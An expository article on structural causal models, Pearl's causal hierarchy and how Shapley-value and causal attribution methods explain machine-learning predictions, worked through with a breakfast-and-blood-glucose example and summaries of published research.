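# Structural causal models and causal inference as a way of explaining machine-learning predictions

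## Structural causal models and the three kinds of "why" question

A structural causal model (SCM) describes mathematically how a set of variables get their values. It contains an equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise. SCMs come from genetics, economics and epidemiology, where people want to know what a treatment or a policy would do. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that looks for understandable reasons behind the outputs of machine-learning systems, have adopted SCMs to define what people want to know when they ask why a system made a prediction. In *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) describe causality and explainable AI as fields that developed separately. They searched four bibliographic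 databases and, after screening the results, kept 51 peer-reviewed papers on how the two fields relate.

A prediction model f maps inputs to a prediction. Its developers fit it to observational data, which is recorded without setting any of the variables, so the fit reflects which variables are associated. These associations are enough for prediction while conditions stay the same, but they do not show what would happen if conditions changed. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) gives the example of symptoms and diseases, whose joint distribution does not show whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. Standard probability notation cannot even express "symptoms do not cause diseases". The conditional probability P(disease | symptom) measures a dependence but not its causal direction.

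### A blood test after breakfast

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, work with an example small enough to compute by hand. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to find out whether the patient has diabetes. The doctor had asked the patient to skip breakfast, and the patient ate anyway. Write C for the carbohydrate in the breakfast, in grams, Y for diabetes (1 if the patient has it, 0 if not) and G for the glucose reading. The SCM is:

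- C = U_C, where U_C is normal with mean 60 and standard deviation 25;
- Y = U_Y, where U_Y is 1 with probability 0.15 and 0 otherwise;
- G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U, where U is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

Each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4 to the reading, so an average breakfast adds 24. Diabetes adds 40. The noise U stands for everything else that affects the reading. The physiology is a deliberate simplification.

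The equals signs work like assignments in a computer program, with the right-hand side determining the left. One could solve the last line for Y, but the rearranged equation would not describe a mechanism, since a high reading does not cause diabetes. The causal graph shows the direction with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, here C → G ← Y. A missing arrow is an assumption that there is no direct effect. This graph has no arrow from C to Y, so under the model this breakfast played no part in causing diabetes.

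In the general definition given by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, an SCM has four parts: the background variables (the noise), the variables of interest, one function for each variable of interest, and the probability distribution of the background variables. They assume the graph has no cycles, so a single draw of the noise determines all the values one after another. Martin and Haufe also require the noise terms to be independent, but Bareinboim and colleagues do not. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that the literature uses "SCM" for both versions. The choice matters because dependence between two noise terms usually represents a common cause that the model leaves out.

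An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside. In the SCM, this means replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving every other equation unchanged. On the graph, it means erasing the arrows into X. The operation assumes what Wang and colleagues call autonomy, which means that replacing one mechanism doesn't change the others. Autonomy can fail. A patient who receives a treatment may change other habits, or the treatment may alter how the clinic measures the outcome, and then the old equation for the outcome no longer holds. An intervention also has to be specific. The "effect of obesity" on heart disease is a standard example of a poorly defined effect, because the many ways of losing weight do not all affect the heart in the same way.

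### Seeing, doing and imagining

Causal questions come at three levels. Bareinboim and colleagues name this ordering after Pearl and match the levels to seeing, doing and imagining. An example of a question about seeing is "What can we learn about a disease from a symptom?" For doing, an example is "If I take an aspirin, will my headache go?", and for imagining, "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" The glucose example gives a number for each level.

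At the level of association, the question is what we can infer about one variable from observing another. Suppose the doctor sees a reading of 140 and knows nothing about the breakfast. The mean reading is 109 for people without diabetes and 149 for people with it. Differences in breakfast contribute a standard deviation of 0.4 × 25 = 10 and U contributes another 10, so the variance in each group is 100 + 100 = 200. A reading of 140 is 31 above the first mean and 9 below the second, so the ratio of the two normal densities is exp((31² − 9²)/400) = exp(2.2), or about 9.03 in favour of diabetes. The odds of diabetes were 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.176 before the test, so they are now 0.176 × 9.03 ≈ 1.59, which gives P(Y = 1 | G = 140) ≈ 0.61.

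Intervention is about what would happen if someone acted. Suppose a nurse puts the patient on a glucose drip and holds the level at 140. The equation for G becomes G = 140. The equation for Y is still Y = U_Y, so P(Y = 1 | do(G = 140)) = 0.15, the same as for a randomly chosen person. Diabetes no longer influences the glucose level, so the reading is no longer evidence of diabetes.

Seeing and doing sometimes give the same result. Among people who happen to eat 100 g, the average reading is 85 + 40 + 6 = 131 (the 6 is 40 times the 15 per cent rate of diabetes). The average would also be 131 if a researcher made everyone eat 100 g, because nothing in the model affects both what people eat and their glucose.

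A counterfactual question concerns one particular case that has already happened. Take a patient who has diabetes, ate 60 g and had a reading of 140. What would the reading have been without breakfast? The answer takes three steps, which *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) sets out in general form:

1. Abduction works out the noise from the facts. Here 140 = 85 + 24 + 40 + U, so U = −9.
2. Action performs the intervention. The equation C = U_C gives way to C = 0.
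3. Prediction runs the altered model with the noise from the abduction step: G = 85 + 0 + 40 − 9 = 116.

Abduction makes this a question about one patient. If a researcher kept everyone with diabetes from eating breakfast, their readings would average 125. This patient's reading would be 116, because the actual reading was 9 points lower than the equation gives without noise, and the calculation applies the same difference to the morning without breakfast.

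The facts do not always determine the noise exactly. If we don't know whether the patient has diabetes, a 60 g breakfast and a reading of 140 fit either diabetes with U = −9 or no diabetes with U = 31, and diabetes is about fourteen times as likely. Abduction then gives a probability distribution over the noise, and we carry out the other two steps for each possibility. The fasting reading is 116 in both cases. But if we asked what the reading would be without diabetes, the answer would be 100 if the patient has diabetes and 140 if not.

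*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes interventional questions, which are typically about the future, from counterfactual questions, which are about the past. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an example from a textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads is worth as much as calling tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every SCM, even complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at a higher level unanswered.

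Statisticians would write this patient's two readings as G(60) = 140 and G(0) = 116 and call them potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman introduced this notation in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin extended it to observational studies in 1974. The structural tradition goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in the 1920s combined linear equations with diagrams to show which variable was the cause. In 1943 the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo represented an intervention as a change to an equation, and in 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold called the operation "wiping out". Pearl has said that a 1991 lecture by Peter Spirtes showed him what this operation does to a graph. In the mid-1990s he combined equations, graphs and potential outcomes in the SCM.

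Every SCM yields potential outcomes, since one can fix an argument and keep the noise, as in G(c) = 85 + 0.4c + 40Y + U. Wang and colleagues also show the reverse translation, which treats the full list of a person's potential outcomes as that person's noise term. In practice, an SCM requires an investigator to assume more. Someone who runs a randomised trial can compare G(60) with G(0) on average without specifying what determines the other variables. An SCM needs a mechanism for each variable, but it then covers every intervention on the system.

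### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Two variables can be correlated without either causing the other, and the graph shows how. One way is through a confounder, which is a common cause of both. Bareinboim and colleagues give a hypothetical medical example in which a confounder reverses the apparent effect of a drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. Resistance also causes high blood pressure in 95 per cent of resistant patients, and doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure.

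The records then show survival of 74 per cent among patients who took the drug and 32 per cent among those who did not. Yet 25 per cent would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40 per cent if no one did. Resistance is the confounder because it makes patients more likely both to take the drug and to survive. A counterfactual calculation on the same model shows that only about 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, so the doctors had mostly been right to withhold it.

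A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. In a second example from Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, diabetes raises glucose, and BMI also raises glucose directly. Diabetes is a mediator between BMI and glucose. BMI is also a confounder of diabetes and glucose, so in this model people with diabetes would have somewhat higher glucose even if diabetes had no effect on it.

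A collider is a common effect of two variables, and in the breakfast example the glucose reading is one. Breakfast and diabetes are independent in the model: knowing what somebody ate says nothing about whether they have diabetes. That changes once the doctor also knows the reading. Bayes's rule gives

P(Y = 1 | G, C) ≈ σ(0.4(G − 0.4C − 109)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity G − 0.4C is the reading minus breakfast's share of it, and the probability passes one half where that difference reaches 109 (109.3 before rounding). Now compare patients who all have a reading of 140. For a breakfast of 60 g the probability of diabetes is 0.94, for 80 g it is 0.40, and for 100 g it is 0.03. A large breakfast accounts for the high reading by itself and leaves little for diabetes to account for.

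A careless reader could conclude from those numbers that carbohydrate protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe got the same pattern when they computed Shapley values, a popular way to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs, on data from this SCM. They call the conclusion absurd. It is wrong because, as the graph shows, breakfast and diabetes are associated only when the comparison holds their common effect fixed.

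Adjusting for every variable in the data can distort an estimate of a causal effect. Holding a confounder fixed removes a misleading association, but holding fixed a collider, or something the collider affects, can create one. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect the analyst set out to measure. The analyst needs the arrows in the causal graph to know which of these will happen.

### Three things to explain

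Suppose a clinic trains a prediction model on many such patients, with the glucose reading and the breakfast as inputs. No model can do better with those inputs than reproduce the probability above, so let f(G, C) = σ(0.4(G − 0.4C − 109)). *Position* (Karimi, 2026) strictly separates this kind of function from the SCM of the world, and the breakfast example shows why. The patient with a 60 g breakfast and a reading of 140 gets a score of 0.94 and asks why.

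The patient may want to know what changes the output of f, which anyone can test by entering different numbers into the formula. The patient may instead want to know how causes in the world affect the output through the inputs of f. To show this, one can add the output to the causal graph as another variable, with an arrow from each input, as Martin and Haufe describe. Breakfast then affects the output both directly and through glucose as a mediator, while diabetes affects it through glucose. A third possibility, perhaps the most likely in a clinic, is that the patient wants to know what causes the real outcome, the diabetes itself.

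The table follows the same patient, with diabetes and U = −9, through some changes.

| What changes | C entered | G entered | Output of f | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 140 | 0.94 | yes |
| A clerk enters 100 g by mistake | 100 | 140 | 0.03 | yes |
| The patient eats 100 g | 100 | 156 | 0.94 | yes |
| The patient does not have diabetes | 60 | 100 | below 0.001 | no |

The clerk's mistake shows that the breakfast entry has a strong negative influence on f, but the amount the patient actually eats has no overall effect on the score. When the patient eats 100 g, the extra 40 g raise the glucose reading by 16, and f subtracts those same 16 points. In this SCM, G − 0.4C equals 85 + 40Y + U, which does not contain C.

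That cancellation depends on f having both inputs. A model with only the glucose reading would have given this patient 0.61, the figure for seeing 140, and 0.98 after the larger breakfast, because the meal affects its prediction through glucose. Under either model, the breakfast doesn't change whether the patient has diabetes.

Diabetes is the reverse case. It is not an input of f, but without it the patient's score would have fallen to almost zero. Prediction here runs from an effect back to its cause, which Martin and Haufe call an anti-causal problem. The output of f is an effect of all the inputs, while diabetes is a cause of one of them, so reading an input's influence on f as an influence on the disease reverses the direction of causation.

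The terminology makes this mistake easier to make. Carloni and colleagues warn that in explainable AI a "counterfactual explanation" means the smallest change to an input that changes a classifier's prediction, which is quite different from a counterfactual in causal inference. For this patient, entering anything above 77.5 g in place of 60 g brings the output of f below one half. This is true of f, but it involves no abduction, and a patient who actually ate 80 g would still get 0.94.

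Karimi divides the questions slightly differently, by what they are about. Asking why most successful applicants are male is a question about the SCM of the world. A question about a network's architecture or weights concerns an SCM of the model itself, whose variables are the layers and outputs. Someone who asks how to change their own loan rejection is asking about a single decision. Answering that question requires knowledge of both f and the world, because the applicant can change only the world and f responds only to its inputs.

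The breakfast model cannot show what caused this patient's diabetes, because Y has no cause in it except noise. Answering that question would require a larger SCM in which BMI or some other variable is a cause of diabetes. Studying f would not provide the answer.

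## Attributing a prediction to the model's inputs

A patient might ask different questions about a score, and the easiest to make precise is what changes the output of f. Feature attribution addresses this question by giving each feature (input variable of the model) a number that shows how much it raised or lowered the prediction. The most common method uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

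The rule needs a value function v(S), which gives the expected result when only the features in the set S are known or set. If N is the set of all n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in v when i joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, so φᵢ is the feature's average contribution over all orders. With two features there are only two orders, and φ₁ is the average of v({1}) − v(∅) and v({1,2}) − v({2}).

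Shapley values always sum to v(N) − v(∅). A feature that never changes v gets zero, two features that always change v equally get equal credit, and the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game. As Rozenfeld (2024) explains in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, no other rule has all four properties. However, these properties are relative to v, which someone still has to choose. This is difficult because f needs a number for every input and has no output when only some of a patient's features are given.

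### Two ways to leave a feature out

Write X for the inputs of a random case and x for the inputs of the case to explain. The conditional value function averages f over the cases that share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The marginal value function keeps the known values and draws the remaining features, R, from the whole population, whether or not the combination is a likely one:

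v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

The two agree when the features are independent, but breakfast and glucose are dependent. The arithmetic is simplest for the log-odds, the quantity 0.4(G − 0.4C − 109) inside σ. The log-odds are 2.8 for the patient who ate 100 g and had a reading of 156, and −7.2 on average, so the attribution has to divide a difference of 10 between the inputs.

| Value function | v(∅) | v({C}) | v({G}) | v({C, G}) | Credit to C | Credit to G |
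|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −7.2 | −13.6 | 9.2 | 2.8 | −6.4 | 16.4 |
| Conditional | −7.2 | −7.2 | 7.6 | 2.8 | −2.4 | 12.4 |

Setting C to 100 lowers the marginal value to −13.6, because f subtracts more for the larger breakfast while the reading stays at the population average of 115. The conditional value doesn't change, because people who eat 100 g also have higher readings, and the two effects on f cancel.

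### Inputs as causes of the output

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, the software package that made Shapley values popular in machine learning, in 2017. They defined v as the conditional average but computed the marginal average as an approximation, since it is much easier to estimate. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal average is the right quantity, and that trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional average better is a mistake.

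Their argument separates the real features of a patient from the numbers that someone enters into the program. As with the clerk's mistake, a new number in the breakfast box leaves the glucose box as it was. An intervention do(X_S = x_S) on the entries therefore cuts them off from the real features and leaves the other entries with their usual joint distribution, including any correlations among themselves. This gives

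E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

which is the marginal value function. The derivation does not require knowing how breakfast, glucose and diabetes affect one another. The only causal fact in it is that the inputs of a program cause its output.

The conditional function can give credit to a feature that the program doesn't use. For example, suppose two binary features are always equal, each being 1 half of the time, and the program is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5. With the conditional function, knowing that x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ = 1, so v({2}) = 1, and v({1}) and v({1,2}) are also 1. The unused feature x₂ therefore gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, half of the available credit. With the marginal function, setting x₂ gives no information about x₁, so v({2}) stays at 0.5, x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets the full 0.5. The conditional result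 is still consistent with Shapley's rule that a feature gets no credit if it never changes v, because v depends on x₂ in that case even though f does not.

Rozenfeld gives the general formula for a linear model β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional Shapley value of x₁ is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

If β₁ = 0, x₁ still gets an attribution of ρβ₂x₁/2. Rozenfeld also shows that, for two features, the conditional values are the average of the values from two causal analyses. In one, x₁ causes x₂, and in the other, x₂ causes x₁, though the data may support neither direction.

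Janzing and colleagues also compared the methods numerically. They used linear functions, for which they took the correct attribution to be a feature's coefficient times its distance from its average. They first simulated three and then ten correlated Gaussian features, setting some coefficients to zero. They then used 10,299 smartphone motion records, and in each of 1,000 runs fitted a linear model to predict one randomly chosen feature from three others. The marginal version had the smaller errors, and in the simulations it was most precise for the features with zero coefficients. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear function the marginal Shapley value equals the attribution they took as correct. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) instead treats the conditional values as the true ones, and reports that assuming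 independent features can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. Because each comparison assumes its own standard of correctness, neither can show which standard to use.

### Inputs that could not occur

A more serious problem is that marginal averaging combines values from different people. In Rozenfeld's example, a model's features include age and possession of a driving licence, so the average can include fifteen-year-old licence holders. In the breakfast example, a glucose reading of 90 is ordinary in the population but lies 3.5 standard deviations below what the SCM predicts for someone without diabetes who ate 100 g. The training data contain no such inputs, so the output of f for them may be arbitrary.

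Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often splicing data points together spoils an explanation. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99 per cent of the points, every feature was a noisy copy of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the other 1 per cent, the first five features copied the opposite value. A trained detector found these outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation should give the five largest Shapley values to the first five features. The marginal explanations failed this test a quarter of the time with minimal noise and two-thirds of the time at the highest noise level, while the conditional ones failed far less often. The marginal calculation splices points together, and splicing two normal points tends to produce the kind of outlier it is meant to explain.

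Developers can also exploit the problem to hide what a model does. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The second network made the same prediction as the first for 98.5 per cent of the data, but its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero. The conditional Shapley values were similar for both networks. A defender of marginal averaging can answer that zero is correct if the second network no longer uses sex directly and gets the same information from other features. An auditor looking for discrimination would still want to know that the predictions had barely changed.

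That answer fails against a cruder trick, which Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) discuss in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed how to build a classifier that uses only a sensitive feature, such as race, when an input is realistic, and switches to other features when an input looks spliced together. Race then decides the outcome for every real person, but the marginal explanation gives it no credit. The explanation is therefore misleading about f itself, at least for the inputs f will receive in use.

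Two of these three authors had written the 2019 defence of marginal averaging with Janzing. Their remedy keeps the intervention but averages only over a region Z of realistic inputs:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

They compared the restricted method with the conditional and marginal methods on two features with correlation 0.85 and an outcome equal to the first. When f was the true function, the conditional method ranked the unused second feature as more important for over 30 per cent of points, the restricted method did so for 4 per cent, and the marginal method never did. They then changed f only outside a region holding 99.9 per cent of the data, and its test error stayed at zero. The marginal method now ranked the second feature as more important for more than half of the points, and the restricted method did so for about 10 per cent. A larger Z brings the values closer to the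 marginal ones but makes them easier to manipulate, so the user has to compromise.

Rozenfeld regards impossible inputs as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, whereas giving credit to an unused feature is an error of principle. This is persuasive if the aim is to explain f, but conditional values also have a sensible interpretation. Frye and colleagues prove that for a perfect model, conditional v(S) becomes P(y | x_S), the probability of the outcome given the known features. They checked the connection on survey data, predicting whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and computed each feature's average gain in accuracy. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single model. Conditional values therefore show which features carry information about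 the outcome, and by that standard the 0.25 given to x₂ in the example is justified. Chen and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 that researchers use marginal values to be "true to the model" and conditional values to be "true to the data".

### Treating the network as a causal model

A different line of work applies the definition of a causal effect to f directly, with no game theory. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, start from the observation that a feedforward neural network already is an SCM. Each unit gets its value from units in the layer below, and noise terms outside the network determine the inputs. Substituting the equations into one another removes the hidden units and leaves only arrows from the inputs to the output. They then define the average causal effect of setting input xᵢ to α as

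ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline,

where y is the network's output and the baseline is the average of the first term as α ranges uniformly over the possible values of xᵢ.

The method assumes that inputs do not cause one another, though they may share a confounder. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph plausibly fit this assumption. Under it, the first term is the marginal value function for the single feature i. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) later dropped the assumption and split the total effect into direct and indirect parts.

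Chattopadhyay and colleagues contrast their measure with Integrated Gradients, a popular method that multiplies each feature's distance from a baseline by the average slope of f with respect to that feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For f(a, b) = ab and a baseline of (2, 2), Integrated Gradients assigns a credit of about 3.5 to a at the input (3, 5) and 51 at (3, 100). They consider this misleading, since a has the same value in both. One could equally say that raising a from 2 to 3 matters more when b is 100. The average causal effect of a is the same for both inputs because it averages over b, but this averaging can also hide a feature's effect completely. If b averages zero, the expected output is zero for every value of a, even though f depends on a.

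In one of their experiments, they trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time, on sequences whose class depended by design on the first three elements. Integrated Gradients attributed the prediction to all three, while the average causal effect attributed none of it to the third. To find out which was right, they replaced each element with noise in a million test sequences. The prediction changed 1,956 times for the first element, 9 times for the second and never for the third. The network had evidently learned to classify sequences without the third element, so an analyst who judged the explanations by how the data were generated would have wrongly preferred Integrated Gradients.

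### What no attribution can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can learn about f from an attribution alone. For example, the user may want to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. The theorems concern attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method gives attributions that sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], where the average is over a baseline distribution. When f is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

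The problem arises even when f has only one feature. Completeness then requires the feature's attribution to be f(x) − E[f(X)]. Changing f outside a small interval around x can change the average, and a large enough change can give the attribution any value. A function that rises at x can therefore have the same attribution as one that falls there. The breakfast entry is a milder example. Its marginal attribution in log-odds is −0.16(C − 60), which is zero for the patient who ate 60 g, although a clerk's error in that entry could reverse the prediction. Because this function is linear, its slope can still be recovered from any patient who ate a different amount, such as one who ate 100 g and has an attribution of −6.4, which is divided by 40 to get the slope, but this method fails when f is nonlinear.

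The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline distribution must put some weight outside the interval of interest, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second condition. Then any rule for deciding between two behaviours on the basis of the attribution satisfies

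specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the second. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Tossing a coin and ignoring the attribution achieves equality.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived models. For functions axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that under mild conditions the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether attributions showed which way to move a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated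 Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients, and other methods that use only the model's behavior near x, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images.

The theorem does not formally cover conditional Shapley values, because f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ shows that they are not linear in the required sense. This exemption matters little, since they equal the marginal values when features are independent. The theorem does not directly cover average causal effects either, because they do not have to add up to a particular total. But for a function of one input, a single effect is again f(x) minus an average, so bending the function in the same way changes it. Plotting the effect for every α, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues do, is safer because the shape of the curve near x does not depend on the baseline.

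Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to state the question exactly and then query f many times. They calculate that, for ten features, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect whether a 5 per cent change in a feature moves the output by more than 1 per cent. The test never gives false positives and finds over 90 per cent of the sensitive cases, provided f does not change too steeply.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attributions to groups of features can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once. In its simulations, two correlated features with equal effects swapped places nearly half the time, whether the software used its marginal or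 its interventional setting. The software's interventional setting is only an approximation, so the simulations are better evidence about the package than about conditional values in theory.

### What a zero means

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, trace much of the disagreement to different ideas of what makes a feature irrelevant. A feature can be irrelevant because f never changes with it, because it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known, or because intervening on it in the world would not affect the outcome. A feature can easily be irrelevant in one of these senses but not another. For example, let X₁ = X₂ and f(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁ + ½x₂. Each feature adds no information once the other is known, yet changing x₁ alone changes the prediction, since f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1. The marginal value function is suited to the first kind of irrelevance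 and the conditional value function to the second.

Even with the right value function, a Shapley value of zero does not prove that a feature is irrelevant, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, where the features are independent with means 0 and 1, and the input is (1, −1). Adding x₁ first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, while adding it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 0 to −1. These contributions average to zero, so x₁ has a Shapley value of zero, although changing x₁ from 1 to 0 would change the output from −1 to 0. Raskutti and colleagues note that nobody has established how often such cancellation happens in practice.

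Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report theirs. They also hold that most attributions are associational and become causal only with assumptions about how the data arose. Janzing and colleagues claim a causal meaning for marginal values without any such assumption. Both positions can hold because Sarpong and Commey are discussing causes in the world, while Janzing and colleagues are discussing only the program. The −6.4 that the marginal method gives the 100 g breakfast correctly describes the effect of the number in the box, but not that of the meal, which had no overall effect on the score. Measuring the meal's own contribution requires a value function that uses the causal graph of the features.

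## Attribution when the features cause one another

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed a value function that lets one feature change another, as a breakfast changes a glucose reading:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Janzing and colleagues had started from the same formula but arrived at marginal averages, because they intervened on the numbers entered into the program. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real features. For example, serving a person 100 g of carbohydrate raises their glucose, but holding their glucose at 156 with a drip does not change what they ate.

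The patient who ate 100 g and had a reading of 156 has a log-odds of 2.8, compared with an average of −7.2. Setting the breakfast alone leaves the average at −7.2, just as observing it did. Setting the glucose alone raises it to 0.4(156 − 24 − 109) = 9.2, since people still eat 60 g on average. Averaging over the two orders gives breakfast ½(0 − 6.4) = −3.2 and glucose ½(16.4 + 10) = 13.2. The marginal values were −6.4 and 16.4.

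Heskes and colleagues split each contribution into two parts. The direct effect is the change in the average output when the feature takes the patient's value and the remaining features keep their distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when the remaining features respond. Breakfast has a direct effect of −6.4 in both orders. If breakfast comes first, it also has an indirect effect of +6.4, because 40 g more carbohydrate raises the glucose reading by 16 points. If glucose comes first, the reading is already fixed and the indirect effect is zero. Averaged over the two orders, the causal Shapley value of breakfast is −6.4 + 3.2 = −3.2, halfway between its direct effect and its total effect on the score, which is zero.

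### Four graphs for the same data

Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = βx₂, so the model ignores the first feature. Both features average zero, and when X₁ = x₁ the average of X₂ is αx₁. Heskes and colleagues describe four causal graphs that could have produced these data. In the first, X₁ causes X₂, as when X₁ is the season and X₂ is the temperature in a model of bike rental. In the second, X₂ causes X₁, as when X₁ is the temperature and X₂ is the season in a model of hotel occupancy. In the other two, the features could be obesity and sleep apnoea, which may share a genetic cause or may each make the other worse.

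The table shows how much credit the ignored feature X₁ gets. X₂ always gets the rest of βx₂. Asymmetric Shapley values are a variant that adds causes before their effects.

| Causal graph | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ → X₂ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |
| X₁ ← X₂ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | 0 | 0 |
| A common cause of both | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |

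The marginal and conditional columns never change, because those methods do not use the graph. Causal Shapley values give X₁ credit only where intervening on X₁ would change X₂.

Suppose a model predicts 100 more bike rentals for every degree above the yearly average of 15 °C and ignores the date. For a 13 °C day in either October or December, it predicts 200 rentals below average, and marginal Shapley values give temperature −200. If the normal temperature is 17 °C in October and 5 °C in December, causal Shapley values give season +100 and temperature −300 on the October day, and season −500 and temperature +300 on the December day. Temperature's value is negative in October because 13 °C is cool for the season, and positive in December because it is warm for the season.

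Heskes and colleagues found this kind of difference in a model they trained on bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal explanations for the two days were almost the same, but the causal ones differed and attributed the predictions to both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues defend the causal version with norm theory, the psychological theory that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. They did not test it on users, and say that user studies are needed to do so.

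Few analysts could draw the full causal graph of their features, but the method of Heskes and colleagues requires only a partial order of feature groups, such as date before weather. For each group, the user states whether the features are correlated because of a common cause, so that setting one does not change the others, or because they affect one another. The software package *shapr* (2025) requires the same information. If all the features are in one group, causal Shapley values equal the older marginal values when a common cause explains all the correlations, and the older conditional values when the features affect one another. Anyone who uses marginal or conditional values to answer a question about the real features is therefore making a causal assumption, perhaps without noticing.

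### Adding causes before their effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had earlier brought in causal knowledge through the orders. They keep the conditional value function and replace the plain average over orders with a weighted one:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [v(i and the features before it) − v(the features before it)],

where π runs over all orders and the weights w(π) sum to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. To favour root causes, Frye and colleagues give weight only to orders in which known causes come before their effects. To favour immediate causes, they reverse the rule. The credits still sum to the whole difference, but two features that always change v equally no longer have to get equal credit. Frye and colleagues see this as an advantage: if one feature completely determines another, an analyst may want all the credit to go to the cause.

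For the 100 g breakfast, the root-cause rule allows only one order, breakfast and then glucose. The breakfast gets 0, its total effect on the log-odds, and the glucose reading gets 10.

The method works with very little causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, and required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. Sex predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, and knowing it therefore provides much of the information in those features. They estimated that sex accounted for roughly 3 per cent of the model's accuracy.

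Such credit has a causal meaning only if nothing confounds the first group with the rest. The conditional value function cannot distinguish a feature that causes another from one that only shares a cause with it, so in the third row of the table X₁ gets credit for an effect it does not have.

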